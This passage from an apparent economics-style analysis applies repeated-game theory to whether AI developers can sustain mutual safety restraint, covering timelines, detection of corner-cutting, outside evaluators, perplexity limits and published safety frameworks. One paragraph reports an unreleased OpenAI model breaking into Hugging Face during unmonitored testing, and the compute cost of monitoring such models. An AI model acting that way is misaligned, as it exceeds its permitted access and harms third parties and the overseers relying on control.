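"Probably in 2027" means at least a 50% chance over that year's four quarters. At 50%, the quarterly chance h is 1 − 0.5^(1/4), or 15.9%, and the discount factor is 0.976 × 0.841 = 0.82. At 75%, h is 29.3% and the discount factor is 0.69.

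Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If that means 40%, the ending chance is 12% a quarter that year. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. If that means a 20% chance that it won't have arrived by then, the ending chance doubles to 24% a quarter in 2028, and the discount factor falls from 0.86 to 0.74.

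*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and when they would agree. It defined this as affordable AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their occupation on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it came, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039, or 0.4% a quarter over roughly 55 quarters.

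| Forecast | Reading | Ending chance per quarter | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Assumed | 8% | 0.90 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 20% by end of 2039 | 0.4% | 0.97 |
| Mowshowitz | 40% by end of 2027 | 12% | 0.86 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 50% by end of 2027 | 15.9% | 0.82 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 75% by end of 2027 | 29.3% | 0.69 |
| Lifland and colleagues, fastest model | 50% by February 2027 | 50% | 0.49 |

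Only the last row falls below 0.6. It comes from one version of their model, which they adjusted to match METR's estimate, and their other methods give medians as late as mid-2028. Still, earlier dates shrink the amount by which the later loss from a breach exceeds the gain, from 30 at 0.9 to about 12 at 0.82 and about 3 at 0.69. At 0.69, a slightly larger gain from a breach or a detection lag of more than a quarter could break restraint.

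The long timelines deserve less weight because experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, well before METR's estimate. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Since those leaders decide whether their firms exercise restraint, the shorter timelines are probably a better guide to the discount factors developers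 act on.

Restraint can itself delay the end. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. If the even-odds date is the end of 2027, two more months reduce the chance of the end coming in any given quarter from 15.9% to 13.8%. The value of lasting restraint in the running example then rises from about 56 to 63. Other kinds of restraint barely delay the end. Lifland's model suggests that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

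### Investors and executives

Impatient investors are unlikely to push a developer below the threshold by demanding higher returns. If the competition has an 8% chance of ending each quarter, the cost of capital would have to exceed 450% a year. Investors could do far more damage by making restraint a threat to the firm's survival, for example if a developer that restrains might fail to raise its next round of funding while one that cuts corners would be sure to raise it. In the running example, cutting corners becomes the better choice once restraint raises the firm's chance of dropping out from 8% to about 12.5% a quarter. Even a firm that cares a great deal about the future may then cut corners, because it doubts that it would survive if it restrained.

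Executives may also discount the future more heavily than their company does. A chief executive who has a 5% chance of leaving each quarter, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a discount factor of 0.898 × 0.95, or 0.85. That factor would fall below 0.6 only if the chance of leaving were above about 33% a quarter, which means an average stay of only about nine months. Executives who keep shares after they leave have a reason to care what happens to the company afterwards. The problem may be worse lower in the company, if the manager who decides whether to skip a test expects to change teams within months.

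## Checking whether rivals can see corner-cutting

The calculations so far assume that if a firm cuts corners in one quarter, its rival notices and responds in the next. Game theorists call what each firm learns about the others' past conduct "monitoring". Monitoring is perfect if every firm sees what the others did. It is imperfect but public if all firms see the same signal, such as a market price, that depends partly on conduct and partly on luck. It is private if each firm sees a different signal and doesn't know what the others saw.

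Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated detection as the central problem of collusion. Each member of a price agreement gains by secretly selling below the agreed price, so the agreement lasts only if the others can detect this. If they detect it slowly or only sometimes, Stigler argued, the members must either set a price close to the competitive one, so that cheating gains little, or limit the agreement to sales they can police. AI developers could likewise settle for modest restraint, or for restraint only in practices that rivals can observe.

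Stigler also calculated how the chance of detection grows with the number of secret discounts. If a rival has a chance p of hearing about any one discount, it has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of hearing about at least one of n. With p at 1%, that is 63% for 100 discounts and almost 100% for 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to the people inside a company who know about a shortcut. If each of ten people has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given quarter, there is about a 10% chance that it gets out that quarter. A company-wide policy is therefore harder to hide than a decision by one training team, because more people know about it.

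### Late or uncertain detection

Suppose a breach always comes to light, but the rival responds only after a detection lag of k quarters. The firm that cuts corners earns T for those k quarters and P from then on. Restraint is at least as good if

R ≥ (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P, which means δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.6. With a quarterly discount factor of 0.9, δ^k is 0.656 after four quarters and 0.590 after five, so rivals can sustain restraint with a lag of a year but not fifteen months.

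Now suppose the rival responds promptly to any breach it notices, but has only a probability p of noticing one each quarter. It never raises a false alarm. Cutting corners for one quarter gains 6 and risks losing 36 from later quarters, so restraint holds if 36p is at least 6, or p is at least 1/6. If each person who knows about the shortcut has a 1% chance of exposing it, at least 19 people would have to know for p to reach 1/6.

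Lag and uncertainty together are much worse than either alone. If an inspector visits once a year, a firm that starts cutting corners just after a visit gains 6 a quarter for four quarters, worth 20.6 today. If the next visit exposes it, the firm loses 4 a quarter from then on, worth 26.2 today. The visit deters the firm only if it has at least a 79% chance of exposing the shortcut.

### False alarms

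A firm usually infers a rival's conduct from the rival's results. Stigler thought the basic evidence of secret price-cutting was a seller winning business it would not otherwise get. But sellers also win business by luck, and Stigler noted that buyers often invent discounts to test other sellers. Similarly, a developer whose new model is surprisingly good may have skipped safety work or had a better idea.

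Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the problem to deciding whether a die is fair. A player expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20. If the chance of losing a round is 30%, a result at least that bad happens about 8% of the time. Losing at least 40 rounds in 100 happens only about 2% of the time, and losing at least 400 in 1,000 almost never happens. More rounds make the evidence clearer, but the player keeps losing money while gathering it.

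Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how firms can collude even when they cannot observe one another's output. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, which firms also cannot observe. The firms hold output down until the price falls below an agreed trigger price, then compete normally for a fixed time before cooperating again. Overproducing earns a firm more now but makes a return to normal competition more likely.

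In equilibrium "no firm ever defects from the cartel", but price wars still start whenever demand is low enough. The firms know that low demand caused the low price, but each joins the price war because it expects the others to, and because firms could safely overproduce if low prices had no consequences.

Robert Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for this pattern in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the east coast in the 1880s, before US law banned such agreements. The committee circulated weekly shipment figures, but a railway that lost traffic could not tell whether a rival had secretly cut its rates. Porter used a statistical model to sort the weeks from 1880 to 1886 into periods of cooperation and price war. He estimated that, other things equal, prices were about 66% higher when the railways cooperated.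 Cooperation broke down and came back several times, as the theory predicts. The data can't rule out actual cheating, since a secret discount might not appear in the recorded rates.

### Putting false alarms into the example

Suppose both developers see the same alarm and stop restraining for good when it sounds. It sounds with probability p in a quarter when one firm cuts corners and with probability f when neither does. Let V be the value of the arrangement to a firm while it lasts, and let W = P/(1 − δ) be the value once it has ended. Then

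V = R + δ[(1 − f)V + fW], so V − W = (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

Cutting corners for a quarter gains T − R and raises the chance of an alarm from f to p. Restraint therefore holds if

T − R ≤ δ(p − f)(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

With p at 0.5 and f at 0.05, the right-hand side is 11.2, which exceeds the gain of 6, so restraint holds until a false alarm ends it, after 20 quarters on average. This prospect lowers the value of restraint to each firm from 100 to about 88. With f at 0.2, the right-hand side is only 3.9, which is less than the gain, so each firm does better to cut corners at once.

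More patience would not help in the second case. As the discount factor approaches 1, the right-hand side rises towards 6 but never reaches it. Patient firms care more about the future, but frequent false alarms leave little future cooperation to protect.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't help either. Suppose the firms review the alarms once a year and act only if at least two of the four quarters produced one. This raises the chance of catching a firm that cuts corners all year from 50% to 69% and slightly lowers the false-alarm rate, to 18%. But the firm has gained 20.6 by the time of the review, and its expected loss is only 9.9.

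The table shows how much worse monitoring the firms can tolerate when they are more patient. The two lower discount factors correspond to 50% and 75% chances that the contest will end in 2027.

| Discount factor | Longest lag | Lowest detection probability, no false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 quarters | 17% | 13% |
| 0.82 | 2 quarters | 33% | 7% |
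| 0.69 | 1 quarter | 67% | Restraint fails even at 0% |

Short timelines therefore make monitoring matter more.

### Knowing who did it

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, gave conditions under which noisy public signals are good enough for a folk theorem. Each action a firm might take must produce signal probabilities that no mixture of its other actions could match. A breach by one firm must also change those probabilities differently from a breach by another, so that the signals help identify who was responsible. If the signals meet these conditions and the range of possible payoffs is wide enough, sufficiently patient firms can come as close as they like to any feasible and individually rational payoffs.

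A plain alarm fails this requirement because it has only two possible signals, on and off. Two firms with two choices each require at least three, such as "no sign of a breach", "probably A" and "probably B".

Firms together lose less from a false alarm if it identifies a suspect. If an alarm doesn't show which firm cut corners, both respond by cutting corners, and their combined payoff falls from 20 to 12 a quarter. If it points to B, B can make amends by restraining itself for a quarter while A cuts corners. Their combined payoff is then 18, and most of what B loses goes to A. The firms in Green and Porter's model can't do this because they all sell the same product at one price, so they can't single out a suspect.

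### When each firm sees something different

Private signals undermine the trigger strategy in another way. Suppose B alone receives a warning that A has cut corners. If B believes that A is following the plan, it will conclude that the warning is false and that A, having seen no warning, will keep restraining. B will then ignore the warning, because preserving the arrangement is worth up to 100 and responding by cutting corners is worth only 70. But if A expects B to ignore warnings, nothing deters A from cutting corners.

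A public warning avoids this problem because each firm knows that the other has seen it too. If B expects A to stop showing restraint, B does better to stop as well. Their responses therefore depend on whether both firms know that they have the same information.

### What developers can see of one another

Rivals see some safety practices clearly and others hardly at all.

| Practice | What rivals can see | What stays hidden |
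|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | The release date | Whether the company used the time for safety work |
| Safeguards | How the public product responds to test questions | Safeguards on internal models |
| Safety testing | Published results | Tests that the company skipped or did not publish |
| Alignment research | Published papers | The staff and computing power it receives |
| Limiting training pace | Models after their release | Current training runs and internal use |

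Even the visible practices can be hard to judge. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not properly check the final version of the model's safeguards. As Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out, outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. A rival would have known that OpenAI had submitted to testing but not whether the safeguards worked.

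Training pace is even harder for rivals to observe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could think its rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Data on its internal models rule that out. A developer that speeds up internally can therefore look restrained for months, especially if it uses its best models for its own research instead of selling them.

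Accidents that become public are also weak evidence of conduct, because a careful developer can still have one and a careless developer can go a long time without one.

### Outside evaluators

A company can let outsiders inspect its work without opening its files to competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic then brought in six METR employees and gave them equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

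Evaluators can learn a lot by working inside a company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and AI use. METR published its findings on 5 November, twelve weeks after the work began. If evaluators reported corner-cutting that quickly, delay would not be the weak point in monitoring.

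Noisy measurements might make it hard to tell whether a rival has cut corners. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. If developers had agreed to progress no more than 1.5 times as fast as before, METR's estimate would have suggested a breach but not established one, even though few outsiders have ever had such good access. A limit on something easier to count, such as the computing power used in a training run, would produce fewer false alarms.

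Evaluators' findings can deter corner-cutting only if they reach rivals. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose both that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

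The redactions follow from a conflict between commercial secrecy and verification by rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, but a rival would need this information to check for itself whether Anthropic was limiting its pace.

A rival doesn't need to know how Anthropic trains its models if it can rely on a trustworthy statement that Anthropic kept within an agreed limit. METR's work shows that such judgments can become public even when they are unwelcome. In an August report, Anthropic publicly estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it was less confident and called a higher figure plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR read both versions and, in its *Review of the "Risks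 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Rivals could read that conclusion without seeing the private figures.

For a trigger strategy, though, "plausible" is a weak signal. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators can seldom offer anything firmer because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to produce and publish much more evidence, partly because this would create common knowledge between companies. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they learn about one another's work mainly from what each publishes.

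Her case for publishing evidence is strongest before there is agreement on what counts as cutting corners. Once developers have a precise rule, a verdict on whether each has followed it could serve much of the same purpose.

Who sees an evaluator's findings also matters. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote each company a private report and also published a public one. Each company decided which non-public evidence about it could go into the public report, but had no editorial control. The private reports may help each company improve, but they don't show corner-cutting to rivals, so any deterrence from these tests has to come from the public report.

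Evaluators must also have access to both developers. If they can expose corner-cutting by A but not by B, B can cut corners without fear of a response. A can foresee this, so proving its own restraint does not give it a reason to maintain that restraint.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a number developers could use to compare their progress. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and argued for using the measure in shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

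Under the plan, each developer would adopt common limits on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Perplexity is attractive as a public signal because it is a number and tracks training progress that rivals otherwise see only after a release.

Twelve days later Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's equivalent figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone could push developers to put more effort into that later stage.

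Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity in OpenAI's own figures, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Almost all the progress between them came after pretraining. Mowshowitz also warns that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because companies train on different data and divide text into different units. Measuring loss per character on a common text would fix the problem of units, but a company could still change its score by training on similar text.

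Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used reasoning models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading developers, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold, especially once a cap had forced everyone to concentrate on other methods.

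Perplexity might detect breaches often enough if the agreement only limits pretraining and an evaluator measures every model on the same secret text. But if the agreement limits capability, a developer can break it through reinforcement learning without changing the model's perplexity. The probability of detecting that breach is zero, below the required 1/6. Evaluators would therefore need measures of later training alongside perplexity, and both companies seem open to using several measures.

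### When openness makes a race worse

Publishing such measurements could also do harm. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they can see a rival close behind. If AI developers behave the same way, a rule meant to slow the race might intensify it by revealing each developer's progress.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, tested how far that result depends on its assumptions. In the original model even the tiniest lead decides the race. Emery and colleagues add luck. If team A's capability minus safety effort exceeds team B's by d, A wins with probability

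1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. The original model is the limit in which m is infinite.

Suppose two teams are level and one cuts its safety effort by a tenth of the maximum, so that d is 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 65% if m is 6, to 88% if m is 20, and to 100% in the original model.

Openness has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead, while teams that discover they are far apart take more care, because the one behind has little chance of catching up. The first effect can dominate when tiny leads are decisive. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and teams that know they are far apart become much more careful, while teams that don't know where they stand remain willing to take risks. In the main case that Emery and colleagues simulate, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if m is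 above about 6.

Emery and colleagues find that risk is lowest when no team knows even its own capability. Real developers know too much about their own models for that, so they can only choose between keeping the information private and publishing it. Emery and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if developers advance by adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knows which algorithm will work. The argument against openness is therefore strongest when the leading developers are close in capability and the one with slightly more computing power can expect to win.

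Like the original, this model has no repeated play, so it leaves out the main benefit of monitoring, which is that information about conduct can deter a breach. A rival can use perplexity figures to learn both whether a developer has kept within a limit and how far ahead it is. If an evaluator published only whether each developer had kept within the limit, rivals would learn much less about who was ahead.

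## Checking whether the threatened response would be carried out

Detection does not deter a firm from cutting corners if the rival that catches it would rather let the matter drop. A threat is credible if, after a breach, the responder does better by carrying it out than by forgiving. Colin's threat to cancel every later division was not credible, because carrying it out would have left him with nothing.

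Two developers could threaten each other in several ways. Under permanent reversion, a breach ends restraint for good. Under tit for tat, each developer starts with restraint and then copies what its rival did the previous quarter. Under a fixed spell of punishment, both developers cut corners for a set number of quarters after a breach and then return to restraint. The table compares these responses at a discount factor of 0.9. A breach gains 6, so deterring it requires a later loss of at least 6.

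| Response | Breacher's later loss | Responder's cost compared with forgiving | After one accidental breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent reversion | 36 | 40 | Restraint never returns |
| Tit for tat | 7.2 | 6.3 | The firms take turns cutting corners and average 9 each |
| One-quarter spell | 3.6 | 4 | Restraint returns after one quarter |
| Two-quarter spell | 6.84 | 7.6 | Restraint returns after two quarters |

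The same lost payoffs appear as 40 in one column and 36 in the other because the responder's loss is valued in the quarter when it responds, one quarter after the breach. The figure of 7.2 for tit for tat applies if the breacher ends the retaliation as quickly as it can, by showing restraint for one quarter while its rival retaliates.

Tit for tat's threat is not credible here. Suppose A cuts corners once. The next quarter, B copies the breach while A copies B's earlier restraint, and they keep swapping roles every quarter after that. B's payoffs run 16, 2, 16, 2 and so on, with a present value of about 93.7. B does better to ignore the breach, because A then copies B's restraint and both firms return to 10 a quarter, with a present value of 100. More patience doesn't help, because tit for tat deters a breach only if the discount factor is at least 0.75, and above 0.75 the victim does better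 to forgive.

B would lose far more under permanent reversion, but the threat still passes the formal test of subgame perfection, because B cannot restore restraint by itself and would only lose by holding back alone. The same is true in every quarter of a fixed spell of reversion, as long as nothing the firms do during the spell can shorten it.

### The shortest spell that deters

Permanent reversion is much harsher than it needs to be. A spell of n quarters deters a breach if

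(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ T − R.

In the running example, each quarter of mutual corner-cutting lowers the breacher's payoff by 4. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, the first quarter's loss is worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 at the time of the breach. That is less than the 6 the breacher gained, so the threat of one quarter would not deter it. A second quarter adds 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, bringing the total loss to 6.84, which is enough to deter the breach.

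A two-quarter spell is only just enough. If the gain were 7 instead of 6, the firms would need a third quarter. Less patient firms would also need longer spells, because two quarters work only at a discount factor of about 0.823 or more, while permanent reversion works down to 0.6. The firms need three quarters at 0.82, which corresponds to even odds that the contest ends in 2027, and four at 0.69.

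Slow detection also means the punishment must last longer. If B takes two quarters to respond, A gains 6 + 5.4 = 11.4 before the punishment starts, and the punishment must last five quarters to outweigh that gain. But a short punishment has a clear advantage when the alarm is false, because restraint resumes afterward.

### Harsher punishments

Some firms are too impatient for even permanent reversion to deter them. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, studied what harsher threats can sustain. He proved that any outcome a credible plan can sustain can also be sustained by a simple plan, with one normal path of play and one punishment path for each player, which is the worst credible punishment for that player. If a player departs from whichever path is under way, including its own punishment, that player's punishment starts from the beginning. Abreu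 called this set of punishments an optimal penal code.

The worst punishments are often severe at first and milder later. The prospect of the milder phase gives the players a reason to carry out the severe one.

The running example does not allow this, because neither firm can push the other below 6. Suppose each developer can also start a price war by selling access to its models below cost. If both fight, each loses 10 that quarter, but a firm that doesn't fight while its rival does loses only 2. Under the plan, both firms respond to any breach by fighting for one quarter and then returning to restraint. If either refuses to fight, both must fight the next quarter instead.

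The plan works at a discount factor of 0.5. A developer that breaches gains 6 but brings on a war that leaves it 20 worse off than restraint would, or 10 in today's value. A developer that sits out the war saves 8 now but brings on another war next quarter, which again loses it 10 in today's value. The plan works at discount factors as low as 0.4, so it could deter developers who expect the contest to end much sooner than permanent reversion allows.

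### The temptation to start afresh

A threat can be subgame perfect and still be hard to believe. Suppose A has cut corners, and the punishment is two quarters in which each firm earns 6 before restraint returns. That path is worth 92.4 to each firm, but each gets 100 if they agree to forget the breach. Neither can make this change alone, so subgame perfection doesn't rule the punishment out, but they can make it together. If A expects this, it expects to keep its gain of 6 and lose nothing, so the threat no longer deters it.

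Harsher mutual punishments make the problem worse because both firms gain more by cancelling them. Each firm gains 40 by cancelling permanent reversion.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a stricter test. A plan fails if, at some point in it, all the players face a worse future than they would at another point in the same plan. A threat of two quarters of mutual corner-cutting fails this test because both firms would rather skip the punishment and start the plan over.

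Both developers would carry out a different punishment, in which A restrains for one quarter after breaching while B cuts corners, and then both restrain. A loses 8 next quarter, or 7.2 in today's value, which is enough to deter the breach. B gets 16 in the punishment quarter and 10 in each later quarter, worth 106 in all, so it would rather punish A than return to mutual restraint immediately, which is worth 100. A would accept the punishment because doing so is worth 92, whereas cutting corners again and facing the same punishment a quarter later is worth 88.8.

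The renegotiation objection assumes that B will believe a new promise from A just after A has broken the last one. If B doesn't, the two firms can't agree on a fresh start, and the original threat stands. The objection is more serious when the breach looks like an accident or a misunderstanding, because B then has more reason to think that A will keep its word next time.

### When the response is itself dangerous

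If other developers respond to one that cuts corners by cutting corners themselves, they spread the harm that restraint was meant to prevent. When this punishment lasts two quarters, the public is exposed to one careless firm for a quarter and then to two careless firms for half a year. Price cartels don't have this problem, because a price war after a breach is good for customers.

This makes the most safety-minded developers the least able to threaten their rivals. Once A has cut corners, B gets 6 by cutting corners too and 2 by continuing to restrain. If B values the added harm from its own corner-cutting at more than 4 a quarter, it prefers to keep restraining. A can see this, so it cuts corners every quarter and earns 16 each time. The one-quarter punishment that survives renegotiation is somewhat more believable, because B gains 6 instead of 4 by cutting corners while A restrains, but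 it still requires B to cut corners despite its objection to doing so.

If A cared as much as B, the problem might go away. A firm that counts its own added harm at more than 6 a quarter doesn't want to cut corners even when its rival restrains. But between 4 and 6, each firm would like to cut corners alone and neither would punish the other for it, so they are back in the game of chicken.

### What developers have written about their rivals

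Several developers have published clauses that tie their own safeguards to their rivals' conduct. Most of these clauses are better suited to justifying a developer's decision to relax its own safeguards than to deterring rivals from relaxing theirs.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires for a type of dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released a system with that type of capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the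 leadership can act without it. The board can reverse the decision.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that went beyond this framework. It was still applying the framework in September, when, in *Path to Astra*, it classified its Astra model as having critical hacking abilities.

The clause is weak as a threat. OpenAI "could" respond but hasn't committed to doing so, and a rival's hidden training run would be hard to confirm rigorously. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also limits how much the response can hurt. In the running example, a full response cuts the breacher's payoff from 16 to 6. If a partial response cuts it proportionally and the discount factor is 0.9, OpenAI would have to go at least two-thirds of the way towards matching the rival, and stay there permanently,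 for the rival to lose more than it gained. A response that strong is unlikely to satisfy the condition about overall risk.

The same promise does have a use. If every developer that relaxed its safeguards kept them stronger than those of the rival it was responding to, two developers could not keep citing each other to justify weakening theirs further. Both could still end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the most careless developer in the industry.

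OpenAI's recent experience shows why a threat to respond in kind would be hard to believe. One of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely. A rival that skipped such monitoring would save a lot of computing power. But the monitoring also protects OpenAI from its own models, so dropping it to punish a rival would put OpenAI itself at risk.

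Google DeepMind's clause was vaguer. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Announcing that version, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, because one developer's protections are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them. The clause did not specify a test or who would apply it. A rival could not have worked out what would trigger a response or what the response would be, so the clause could hardly deter a breach, though the company could use it to excuse a change of policy. The company has revised the framework twice since then, most recently in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and the wording may have changed.

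Anthropic takes nearly the opposite approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists situations in which the company will hold back because of what its competitors are doing. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions. It will delay its own development if necessary.
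- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make that strong case itself or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The promise to match careful competitors is close to a trigger strategy. Anthropic is bound to match them as long as they all stay careful and is released if one of them cuts corners, so they have something to lose. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. That is probably good for safety, but it weakens the threat, because a competitor that expects Anthropic to hold back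 anyway loses little by cutting corners.

Anthropic has made it harder to justify going ahead by arguing that other developers' systems already pose the risk. Normally its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on this argument, they also need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must then explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

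All three companies can rewrite these policies. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, although most of the changes were small. A company can therefore decide to forgive a breach instead of carrying out its response, or relax its policy when nobody has breached anything. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which they could do without a formal clause.

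### Two industries that policed themselves

Chemical makers and nuclear operators have both tried to police their own safety, but with very different penalties. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main US chemical industry association introduced a programme called Responsible Care. Its members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years, members reported on their own progress, and the association did not require outside audits. It was also unlikely to punish a firm that fell short.

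Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of chemical firms that were members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, with those of non-members between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members.

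These results fit the theory well. Membership improved a firm's image, and a firm could get that benefit without doing the costly part of the programme. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and emissions are only one part of safety, so the programme may have helped in ways the figures don't measure. The association began requiring independent certification in the 2000s, after the period King and Lenox studied.

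The nuclear industry's scheme had real penalties. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and all operators of commercial reactors in the country belong to it. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it has shown them to the operators' chief executives at an annual meeting, where those with poor grades face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

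These penalties are more credible than a threat to abandon restraint, because nobody has to run a reactor less safely to embarrass a careless operator or charge it more for insurance. The other operators also have good reason to impose them. Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry, and federal law requires every operator to contribute to compensation if any one of them has a sufficiently costly accident. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for this shared fate.

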